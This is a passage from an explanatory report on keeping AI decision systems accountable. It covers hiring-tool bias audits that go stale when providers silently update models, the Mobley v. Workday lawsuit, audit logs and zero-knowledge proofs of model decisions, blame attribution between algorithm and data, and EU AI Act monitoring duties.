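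According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law or may have no tool that the law covers, and an outsider can't tell which. Complaints are little help, because applicants often do not know that software screened them. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, lists other weaknesses, including poor handling of complaints and inadequate reviews of the audits that employers did post. DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

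Better enforcement would get more employers to post audits. It would not make those audits describe the model in use ten months later.

### An audit repeated a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how long an audit result lasts by repeating the same investment-screening audit over 13 months. A language model received a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool and one line about its founder, then answered whether it would invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

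The 216 founder profiles combined two genders, six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma), three names for each combination of gender and origin, and six universities. Three universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were lower-ranked ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model assessed every profile 25 times, which took 5,400 calls. Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. In October 2026, six models assessed the original pitch and five new pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

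The study focuses on the *elite premium*, the extra money that founders from elite universities get. This premium was useful because it was large and appeared in every model, so a change over time would be easier to detect. Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair, since a degree is not a protected characteristic and may help predict a founder's prospects.

A year later, only one of the first four models could still be tested under its old name. The table also compares the notice each company promises in its policy with the notice it gave.

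| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available; OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | None for stable versions | 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
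| DeepSeek-V3.1, run by Together AI | Together AI removed it from the service Facchini used on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown |

### The same name with different results

GPT-4.1 has a dated identifier, which is meant to refer to one fixed version. Facchini sent it identical prompts in both years. The table gives some of the results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

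| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite premium fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, on an average investment of roughly €120,000. The 5,400 answers came from only 36 names, and the model may react to a name for reasons unrelated to the founder's gender or origin. When Facchini treated the names as the units, no single effect had changed by more than chance could explain. An auditor who treated the answers as independent would instead conclude that the elite premium had fallen (p = 0.029 after correcting for the number of effects tested). A joint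 test of all nine effects did find a change (p = 0.005), so there is good evidence that the overall pattern changed but only weak evidence that any particular effect did.

How much a model's results vary when nothing has changed is also uncertain. GPT-4.1's elite premium moved by 0.10 in a year but by only 0.01 in the following five weeks, which suggests that the yearly change was more than noise. But the premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 moved from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks under an unchanged name. If this was ordinary variation between runs, the yearly change in GPT-4.1 is less remarkable. If Anthropic had changed something, even quarterly audits would be too infrequent. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model and so cannot tell these explanations apart.

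The study distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering a safety filter, a default setting or the computers it runs on. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model that the name refers to. On 8 October 2026, for instance, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If an employer had audited the older model on 14 September, its audit would have been out of date after 24 days.

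Facchini leans towards version drift as the explanation for GPT-4.1's results. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect the answers, but no document records such a change between the two tests. Facchini cannot rule out from the answers alone that OpenAI had substituted another model, and did not keep the records in 2025 that would be needed to prove which version ran.

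### New models with the same preference

Most organisations would have moved to newer models by September 2026. Facchini compared the four original models with their successors and added Claude Fable 5.1, which had no predecessor in the study. The elite premium was positive in all sixteen runs on the original pitch, including the October repeats. Across the original pitch and the five new ones, it was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

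The size and form of the premium were much less stable. DeepSeek's new model changed the most:

| DeepSeek | Original, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders funded | 59% | 74% |
| Gap in funding rate, elite minus others | 7 points | 33 points |
| Gap in amount among funded founders | €30,435 | €9,403 |

An audit has to measure both who gets funded and how much they get. An auditor who checked only the amounts among funded founders would report that the gap had shrunk by two-thirds, and would miss that founders without an elite degree had become far less likely than elite ones to be funded. Their impact ratio, which is their chance of funding divided by that of elite founders, fell from 0.89 to 0.63. New York's formula would have detected this if it covered education. But GPT-4.1 funded every founder in both years, so its impact ratio was 1.00 even though it gave elite founders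 thousands of euros more.

Whether Mistral's elite premium grew or shrank depends on the scale. It rose from a d of 0.23 to 0.51, but in euros it narrowed slightly, from about €24,000 to €20,000. The new model's amounts varied much less, and d is larger when the same gap is divided by a smaller standard deviation.

Only OpenAI's two models ran on the same day. In the other three pairs, the original and its successor ran a year apart, so Facchini cannot attribute the whole difference to the new model. OpenAI's newer model had nearly twice the elite premium of GPT-4.1 in euros, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. An employer that relies on an audit of last year's model has less need to separate these causes, because the figures are wrong for the model it uses now, whatever changed them.

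### Can a bias persist while the evidence expires?

Facchini calls the explanation for these results *evidence anchoring*. Different companies train language models on similar data, so a bias can be common to the whole class of models and persist after any one of them is replaced. An audit covers one model on one date. If a third party controls that model, the audit result can go out of date without the organisation that relies on it noticing, even though the bias it recorded is still there.

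The elite premium fits this description well. Someone who read the 2025 results and expected Harvard founders to get more money in 2026 would have been right about the direction but often wrong about the amount. The premium for French names does not fit, because it disappeared from GPT-4.1 within a year. So auditing many models from several providers, which Facchini recommends as one solution, can show which biases to expect from the next model, but it can't give an employer the impact ratio of the tool it is using.

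The theory also has less support than the number of calls suggests. Facchini developed it and the three hypotheses about persistence and drift after collecting the data from the first two dates, so those data can show only that the theory is consistent with what had already happened. However, the prediction that the elite premium would appear across different pitches was recorded in a dated plan before the October test, and it largely held.

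ChatGPT generated the founders' names, and nobody checked whether people or models associate them with the intended gender and origin. With three names per gender in each group, one unusual name could distort the result. These problems affect the findings about French or Roma founders much more than the finding of an elite premium, which depends on the university. The study also covers a single invented task, with no real founders or job applicants. It shows that audit results can go out of date within a year, but not how often this happens in hiring.

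### What providers tell their customers

An employer could keep its audit current if providers announced every change. Facchini examined 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of six companies and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or notice of changes. The promised notice periods are in documentation that the companies can edit. For example, Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice before it retires a model is missing from its commercial terms. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, both companies gave half of what they had promised. Large customers may have better private contracts. Only one person classified the passages, with help from a language model.

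In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored disclosure by nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host other companies' models, using public documents and ordinary access. They call a change a *silent update* if it affects how a system behaves and no public notice links it to a named version and date. All nine model providers give their versions dated or numbered names, and seven publish numerical safety results, but none of the nine lets an outsider verify that the system answering a request is the one the provider tested.

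A model's name is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed, because many names are *aliases*, which the provider can redirect to newer models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers publish a central list of which dated version each alias refers to. The same model can also behave differently depending on where it runs. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, so an audit of a model on OpenAI's own service may not apply to the same model on Azure.

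Contract terms can also hinder outside checks. Six of the nine providers have terms that either ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses so broadly that they could discourage benchmarking. These terms are probably not aimed at a bank's compliance team, but they might be aimed at an independent auditor that tests many models.

Abraham and Bucknall's scores come from one person's reading of public material, although a second researcher checked the evidence. Where a disclosure is missing, a customer can't tell whether the provider has changed the model. They also found that better disclosure is practical. For example, the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version with a code calculated from its contents, so an auditor can confirm later that the same version is still running.

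### Who answers to the rejected applicant

When a provider's update makes a hiring tool less fair, the employer can deny responsibility because it did not change the tool, while the provider can argue that it rejected no one. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications, tests the provider's argument. Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was turned down for all of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

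In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to proceed. Federal discrimination law defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. She reasoned that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if it takes over a traditional task such as rejecting candidates, whether it uses software or people. She rejected the separate claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that the company finds workers for employers.

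Lin had asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical provider that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, while its customers do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if providers could not be liable either, nobody would be. Undisclosed updates make it more likely that employers won't know what a tool is doing. Ignorance is a weaker defence against a claim of *disparate impact*, which concerns a practice that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, whether or not anyone intended it.

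In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). HR Dive reports that in 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately.

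Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 bears most directly on provider responsibility. The fullest account, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, cites the order page by page. It reports that Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, runs and controls its tools from its headquarters in the state. She held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, so the claim against Workday does not depend on its customers' liability. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) adds that the claims can cover applicants outside California.

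Lin also allowed a disability claim alleging that the tools use medical leave and similar patterns as signs of illness. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs lacked permission to add them. All these rulings concern whether the claims can go ahead, and no court has decided that Workday's tools discriminate.

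Workday maintains that its software evaluates qualifications and that the employer chooses. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, replies that a reviewer who sees only recommendations, and must get through many of them, may be able to do little except approve them. This objection is fair where employers follow the tool almost automatically but weak where recruiters read every application. Workday's customers will differ in how they use the tool, and the lawsuit has not yet established those facts.

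Dividing responsibility by who controlled the changes is sounder than dividing it by who made the final choice. The provider should answer for what it changed and whether it told its customers, and the employer should answer for rejecting people on the strength of an old audit. This division gets harder when the provider's software runs on another company's general-purpose language model. Lin's reasoning depends on employers having delegated part of hiring, and they have delegated nothing to the company that supplies the model. That company could cause the change in selection rates and still be outside Lin's theory.

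Applicants also need evidence, and the provider has most of it. On 29 May 2026, another judge in the case ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results in their legal work (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Charap and Houri (2023), whose case history runs to December 2025, also report a dispute about HiredScore, a screening tool that Workday acquired separately. A lawsuit over years of rejections has to deal with more than one tool, and an audit of one provides little evidence about people screened by another.

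### Annual audits, audits after a change and continuous checks

An annual audit has a predictable cost and uses real applicants, but it doesn't cover changes made between audits. If a provider replaces the model once a year on a random date, the published figures will describe the old model for an average of six months before the next audit. A small employer can't easily audit more often, because it may need a year to collect the 700 applicants in the earlier example, and even then the ratio is imprecise.

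An audit after each change avoids most of that delay. Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the kind of change. A large shift in a model's capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a notice. Their thresholds are only illustrations, but some grading is necessary. If every adjustment to OpenAI's infrastructure required a new audit, an employer might have to pay for several a year.

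A new model has no past decisions to audit, so the auditor would have to run last year's applications through it. The employer could do this before switching if it gets enough notice and can use both models for a while. Three months would usually be enough. But Google announced its redirect in a changelog entry dated the day it took effect. These audits also miss any change the provider does not announce.

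Provider notices also miss changes in the applicants. Suppose a tool selects 60% of experienced candidates and 20% of inexperienced ones, regardless of sex. If half the men and half the women are experienced, both groups have a selection rate of 40% and the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer then recruits at a women's college and only a quarter of the women who apply are now experienced, the women's selection rate falls to 30% and the impact ratio falls to 0.75. This is a covariate shift, and no provider would send a notice about it.

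An employer can detect unannounced changes to the model with continuous checks, sending it the same set of invented candidates every week and comparing the answers. These checks need no real applicants, but they need staff to investigate alarms, and a small change is easy to miss. With 5,400 calls per run and the stricter test based on names, Facchini could reliably detect a change in the elite premium only if it was about 0.18 or more. The premium's fall of 0.10 in GPT-4.1 was well below that. A provider could also tune its model to do well on candidates it recognises. And because the candidates never change, the check would not reveal the effect of recruiting at a women's college.

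Each method covers part of what the others miss, so combining them is probably the cheapest sound approach. A weekly check that detected a possible change in the model, or a notice from the provider, would trigger a test on last year's applications. The annual audit would continue, to catch changes in the applicants. New York could support this by amending its law so that an audit lapses when the provider replaces the model. Organisations with the necessary skills could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers and decide when it changes.

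Most employers can't run weekly tests, and many buy finished hiring software that gives them no way to submit invented candidates. Having thousands of customers test the same model separately would also be wasteful. The provider could pay an independent auditor to test the model once for all of them and publish the result with the model version and date. Employers would still have to check the effect on their own applicants. The law would have to require publication, since the ruling in Workday's case shows that a provider can keep its bias tests secret by running them through its lawyers.

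## Reconstructing and proving how a past decision was made

An audit describes a model on a particular date, but a person contesting a decision needs to know which model was used in her case. Suppose the loan applicant on short contracts asks, two years after being refused, which model, data and threshold the lender used. The lender has since retrained its model twice and raised its threshold from 10% to 12%. It runs her old file through the current model, gets a risk of 7% and tells her it would now accept her. That doesn't answer her question, because the model, the threshold and the economy have all changed.

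Only records from the time can prove how a past decision was made, and organisations lose them easily. Amsterdam's staff could not recreate the split between their training and test cases, and Facchini had not kept the records that would prove which version of GPT-4.1 ran in 2025.

### What the lender must have kept

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes *reviewability*, keeping records at every stage of an automated decision so that someone can examine it later. The idea comes from English administrative law, where a judge reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the official reached it properly, not whether it was right. For example, the official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can check much of this for a model without understanding its formula, by looking at the features its designers chose,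 the training data and the values entered for the person concerned.

Their framework has four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating it afterwards. Applied to the refused applicant, it gives roughly this list:

| Question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What information did the lender use about her? | The values that went into the model, with their sources and dates, and any gaps the software filled |
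| Which model scored her? | The version, a stored copy of it, its settings and the code that prepared her data |
| How did the score become a refusal? | The score, the threshold in force that day, any other rules and any change made by staff |
| What did the developers train and test the model on? | The exact datasets, how the developers split them, and the test results |
| Why was the lender still using it? | The dates and results of later checks, complaints, and the name of whoever approved continued use |

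Cobbe and colleagues stress that these records must show what happened, because staff often depart from written procedures. For example, the lender's manual might require an employee to review every refusal, while the log shows that he approved the refusal of her application in four seconds.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, turn a similar list into a single dated log. They describe an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings it ran with, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations this information is scattered across software tools and emails. The dated log also records approvals and waivers, so an investigator can see what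 changed and who allowed it.

The log should also be *tamper-evident*, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. A common method uses a hash function H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the file changes the fingerprint. Each entry eₜ gets the fingerprint hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ), which depends on the entry and the previous fingerprint. If the lender rewrites an entry from March, every later fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copies that outsiders hold. But the method can't show that an entry was true when the lender wrote it.

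### Repeating a decision and judging it

Even a complete log may not show whether a decision was appropriate. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes records that let a reviewer repeat a decision from records that let her judge it. In the paper's example, a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 goes through because the threshold for a manual check is 0.75, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. The score and the threshold explain why nobody checked the payment. To judge the decision, a reviewer also needs to know whether the model was reliable for payments of that type and why the company had chosen 0.75.

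The lender could reproduce its decision to refuse the applicant, since 14% is above the 10% cutoff. It could defend that decision only with records of when it last tested the model and on whom. Solozobov proposes checking whether an organisation's records are sufficient without waiting to learn which decisions were wrong. This suits refused loans, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. His six categories of record are a useful checklist, but they rest largely on his own earlier papers, and he has not tested them in a real organisation.

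### A sealed fingerprint and a proof

The applicant may not trust a log that the lender wrote and stores. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes cryptographic evidence that she could check without seeing the model. The aim is *procedural regularity*, meaning that the decision maker applied the same announced rules in every case.

The first tool is a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender combines its model m with a long random number r and publishes the fingerprint H(m, r). Nobody can work out the model from the fingerprint, and the lender can't later produce a different model that matches it. The random number matters most when the sealed item is easy to guess. For example, a loan decision has only two possible values, so without r anyone could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched.

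The second tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a loan, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Before using the model, the lender publishes a commitment A to the model and its threshold, in a place that fixes the date.
2. When it decides on an application, it makes a commitment B to the applicant's data and a commitment C to the decision.
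3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model and threshold in A, applied to the data in B, give the decision in C.
4. The applicant or anyone else checks the proof with ordinary software. If the dispute reaches a court, the judge can order the lender to open the commitments.

If A is the same for every applicant, applicants can see that the lender used the same rules for everyone. If the lender has lost or destroyed what it sealed, a court can assume that the contents would have hurt the lender's case.

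Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the lottery that awards 50,000 American residence visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government picks the winners, and programming errors led it to announce wrong results for the 2012 lottery. Publishing the list of applicants would invade their privacy, and nobody could repeat the draw because the software took its random numbers from the computer it ran on. Kroll and colleagues propose that the State Department commit in advance to its software and the applications, draw a random starting number in public, and prove that the announced winners follow from these. Officials could still add fake applications before sealing the list, which is harder to rule out.

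### How large a model the method can handle

Checking a calculation can take far fewer steps than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that two square tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows, multiply to give a third. Redoing the multiplication the ordinary way takes about a billion steps. A checker can multiply both sides of the claim by the same random list of 1,000 numbers, which takes about three million steps. If the claim is false, the two results will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use similar random checks while keeping the numbers hidden.

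Producing the proof takes the most computation. One run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, takes over 100 million multiplications, and the proof has to cover them all. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) divides the work by proving each of the model's 12 layers separately and linking the proofs with a chain of fingerprints, which ensures that each layer starts from the previous layer's output. For functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications, it uses a table of 65,536 precalculated values.

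Progress has been quick. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports proving GPT-2 in about a sixth of the time an earlier system needed on the same hardware. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) handles a very small model on a laptop. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives figures for zkGPT, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures an older system, zkLLM, on a much larger model.

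| System | Parameters in the model | Time to produce a proof | Proof size or time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jolt Atlas* | 0.25 million | 14 seconds | 0.5 seconds to check |
| *ZKTorch* | 117 million (GPT-2) | 10 minutes | 12 seconds to check |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | under 25 seconds | 101 KB |
| NanoZK | 124 million (GPT-2) | 14 minutes, projected | 83 KB |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | 183 KB, 2.4 seconds to check |

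The times come from different hardware, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The NanoZK figure is an extrapolation from tests on much narrower layers. Proofs also take longer for longer inputs. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 took 73 seconds with an input of four tokens (words or parts of words) and about 1.8 times as long with 32 tokens, far fewer than a loan file contains.

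Faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a protocol that seals a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proof is about 3.4 MB and it relies on an assumption about how models behave instead of a standard cryptographic one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers by proving only a sample of the layers, although that result comes from a single run. If the provider had altered one layer, a check of eight random layers would have a 10% chance of finding it. If the provider had substituted a different model, checking any layer would probably reveal it. The provider must not be able to influence which layers the checker picks.

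Most credit models are much smaller than any of these. A scoring formula with 15 features needs a few dozen calculations, so a lender that uses one could prove every decision with little computation. Proofs for a large language model take far more computation, which is an obstacle for an employer that uses one to screen job applicants. Such an employer also can't commit to a model it has never had, so the provider would have to publish the commitment.

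### A valid proof of a wrong decision

Under Wang's definition of the guarantee, a proof has a negligible probability of passing if the output is not what the committed model gives for the committed input. For a model with 32 layers, that probability is about 3 in 10³⁷. The lender could meet this standard for the applicant's refusal, because its model does put her above the threshold. The calculation does not include her true risk of 6%. The lender could have produced an equally valid proof for refusing a similar applicant before her trade recovered, when refusing was correct.

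The inputs can be wrong too. If the lender recorded her income incorrectly, commitment B seals the incorrect figure. This still helps her, because the lender can't correct the file without detection after she complains. She can ask to see the sealed figures and compare them with her payslips.

The commitment to the model can also help her. Suppose the lender publishes the same commitment every month from March to September, and her trade recovers in June. She can then prove that the lender did not change its model between June and September, though she still needs other evidence that the risk fell. If the lender rents its model, a new commitment would reveal an update that the provider had not announced.

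A lender might also want to prove which data produced its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to training, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. It estimates proving time by adding up the times from separate tests of each operation on artificial data, so it doesn't show how long a complete proof would take. Even a perfect proof of training would only confirm that the lender used the loans it named, which could all predate the recovery.

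### A fairness result for the wrong applicants

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a model has a certain property, such as a particular impact ratio on a named dataset. Whoever chooses the dataset can therefore influence the result. The hiring tool that ignored sex had an impact ratio of 1.00 at first, but 0.75 after the employer recruited at a women's college. Its provider could still prove a ratio of 1.00 on the earlier applicants, without revealing anything else about the model.

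Kroll and colleagues also suggest showing that reversing an applicant's sex would not change the decision. The hiring tool passes this test for every applicant, although it now selects a smaller share of women than of men.

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. Kroll and colleagues partly agree, saying that policymakers must supply the precise definition of fairness their tools need and that people should still review decisions afterwards. Kim's objection shows that a certificate is not enough to establish that a decision was fair, but the tools are still useful for checking a definition of fairness once someone has chosen it.

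A lender that wants to prove its model is fair should at least not choose the dataset itself. It could seal its model before a regulator chooses the test cases. Better still, it could prove the ratio for everyone it made a decision about in the last three months, using the data it sealed for each person. As in the visa lottery, someone would have to check that the list of people was complete.

### Dividing blame between the algorithm and the data

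Once records show that a model was wrong, the developer may blame poor data, and the data supplier may blame the developer's choice of algorithm. *Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2021) proposes a way to divide the credit or blame, called Extended Shapley. The method builds on the Shapley values that Mougan and colleagues used to divide a prediction among features.

The method compares an algorithm A with a baseline B. Let v_A(S) be the performance of A after training on a set of cases S, and let n be the number of training cases. The algorithm's share is

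φ_A = Σ [|S|!(n − |S|)!/(n + 1)!] × [v_A(S) − v_B(S)],

where the sum covers every possible subset S of the training data. In practice, a program picks a size between 0 and n at random, draws that many cases, trains both algorithms on them and records the difference in performance. The algorithm's share is the average difference over many such draws. The training cases receive the rest of A's performance.

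One experiment imitates a shift between training and use. One group of cases is mislabelled in the training data but labelled correctly in the test data. Algorithm A can draw a more complicated boundary than algorithm B, so it learns the wrong labels. When the group makes up 20% of cases, A is 80% accurate in the test and B is 100% accurate. A simple comparison attributes the whole 20-point gap to A. Extended Shapley attributes less of it to A, because the gap is smaller on some subsets of the training data, and attributes part of it to the mislabelled cases. The example is artificial and assumes that both algorithms always find their best possible boundary.

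In another experiment, Yona and colleagues trained software to guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,000 images, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people. The software was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. Extended Shapley attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data.

That result depends heavily on the baseline, which they assumed to be perfectly equal. A program that always gives the same answer, which they suggest as a possible baseline, doesn't fit that assumption, because it would be right about every man and wrong about every woman, or the reverse. Random guessing would fit better, since it is about equally accurate for everyone whatever the training data. If they had used the algorithm as its own baseline, its share would have been zero. In a lawsuit, a developer and a data supplier would each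 propose the baseline that favoured them, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between the two.

The method also counts models that nobody used. In a test on predicting ovarian cancer, a random forest was less accurate than logistic regression (69.0% versus 71.9%) but still got a positive score because it did better on smaller training sets. A patient who received a wrong prediction would reasonably care only about the model her hospital used.

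Legal responsibility depends on what people knew, what they had a duty to do and whether they could have prevented the harm. Extended Shapley measures none of these. In the applicant's case, the data were accurate when the lender collected them and the algorithm may have been a sensible choice. The fault lay in the manager's decision to use the model after June without checking it, and the formula assigns no share to the manager. Extended Shapley could still help the lender decide whether to replace the algorithm or collect better data.

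### Secrets, privacy and the cost of keeping records

Lenders have reasons to limit what they disclose, since a competitor could copy a model and applicants could learn to manipulate it. But few of the records in the applicant's list are trade secrets. The lender can tell her the version number, her own data, her score and the date of the last test without revealing the formula, and a judge can examine the rest in private. Kroll and colleagues point out that courts often work with partial information, for example when they seal juvenile records or restrict classified evidence.

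Privacy is a harder problem, because the lender would have to keep the financial details of people it refused. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could harm people if they leak, and that police or intelligence agencies may want them. Recording everything can also give a reviewer too much irrelevant material to search. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a cryptographic record system for cases where even the rules on access to encrypted data are secret. The system prevents back-dating, keeps the contents private, and allows deletion while holding the record keeper accountable for it. A lender could use something similar, but once it had deleted the applicant's data, she could not work out what they were from a fingerprint alone.

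Storing records and models is much less demanding than producing proofs. If each decision takes up 5 KB, a million decisions need 5 GB. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at two bytes each, and the lender needs only one copy of each version. At zkLLM's speed, proving a million decisions by a model that size would keep one graphics processor busy for about 12 years. However, the commitments are all the lender has to make at the time of the decision. It can produce proofs later for the few people who ask, provided that it still has the model and their data.

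Solozobov suggests full records for some decisions and shorter ones for others. A lender that follows this advice should keep full records of refusals, since those are the decisions people contest. It could also give each refused applicant a receipt containing her data, the score, the threshold, the model's commitment and the random numbers needed to open B and C. She could then keep her own evidence as long as she liked, and the lender could delete her file after a fixed period and keep only the old model.

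To show that the risk for people like her had fallen, she would need evidence from other borrowers, which the receipt would not provide. The lender could keep monthly totals of loans and defaults by trade and type of contract, without names. It would have to combine very small groups so that nobody could identify a borrower from the totals, but this might hide a change in risk for a trade with only a few borrowers.

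## Laws that require checks after deployment in Europe and the United States

A lender may have little reason to keep monthly default figures for each trade unless a law requires it to check its model. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has unusually detailed rules requiring such checks. Its main duties concern *high-risk* systems, which it lists by use. The listed uses include credit scoring, recruitment, grading students and decisions on public benefits, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, so they do not yet bind a lender.

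The refused applicant on short contracts is a good test of these duties. Suppose her lender bought its model from a provider. The model still estimates her default risk at 14%, although the true risk fell to 6% when her trade recovered in June. Nobody has altered the model, so a duty can help her only if it applies when conditions change but the model does not.

### Accuracy and monitoring

*Article 15*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an appropriate level of accuracy, perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and are as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment. A model that estimates more than double the true risk for a group is no longer performing consistently for that group, so the provider is arguably in breach.

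The provider could reply, however, that the Act sets no figure for "appropriate" accuracy, and that the words "designed and developed" suggest a careful design may be enough even if accuracy falls later. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but an average can hide a large error for a small group. If 2% of applicants resemble the woman on short contracts, overestimating their risk by 8 percentage points raises the average estimate by only 0.16 points.

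Article 72 is more useful to her. It requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still complies with the Act. The duty therefore covers the recovery even if no specific event triggers it. But the provider depends on the lender for most of the data, and the lender has no repayment records for people it refused. The article does not require the lender to approve a random sample of them to learn whether they would repay.

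Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe and, where they control the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider and the national authority. A European hospital whose sepsis alert began to fail during an epidemic would have to take these steps even if the software had not changed. A lender that refused loans to too many people from one trade could argue that no fundamental right was at stake, unless its mistakes mainly affected a protected group.

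Banks also get a concession, as they meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplication, but those rules exist largely to keep banks financially sound, and a bank can remain so while turning away good customers.

### Incidents and logs

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authority, usually within 15 days of learning about it. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A wrongly refused loan does not by itself meet this definition. A pattern of refusals that broke discrimination law would, but the deadline would not start until someone found the pattern.

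Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise. If the applicant asks about her refusal two years later, the lender may have lawfully deleted the logs. Banks keep their logs with the documents that financial services law requires, which may help her if those rules set a longer period. The Act specifies what the log must contain for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but not for credit scoring, so a credit-scoring log could meet the requirement without recording the lender's threshold.

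### An outdated model and a repaired one

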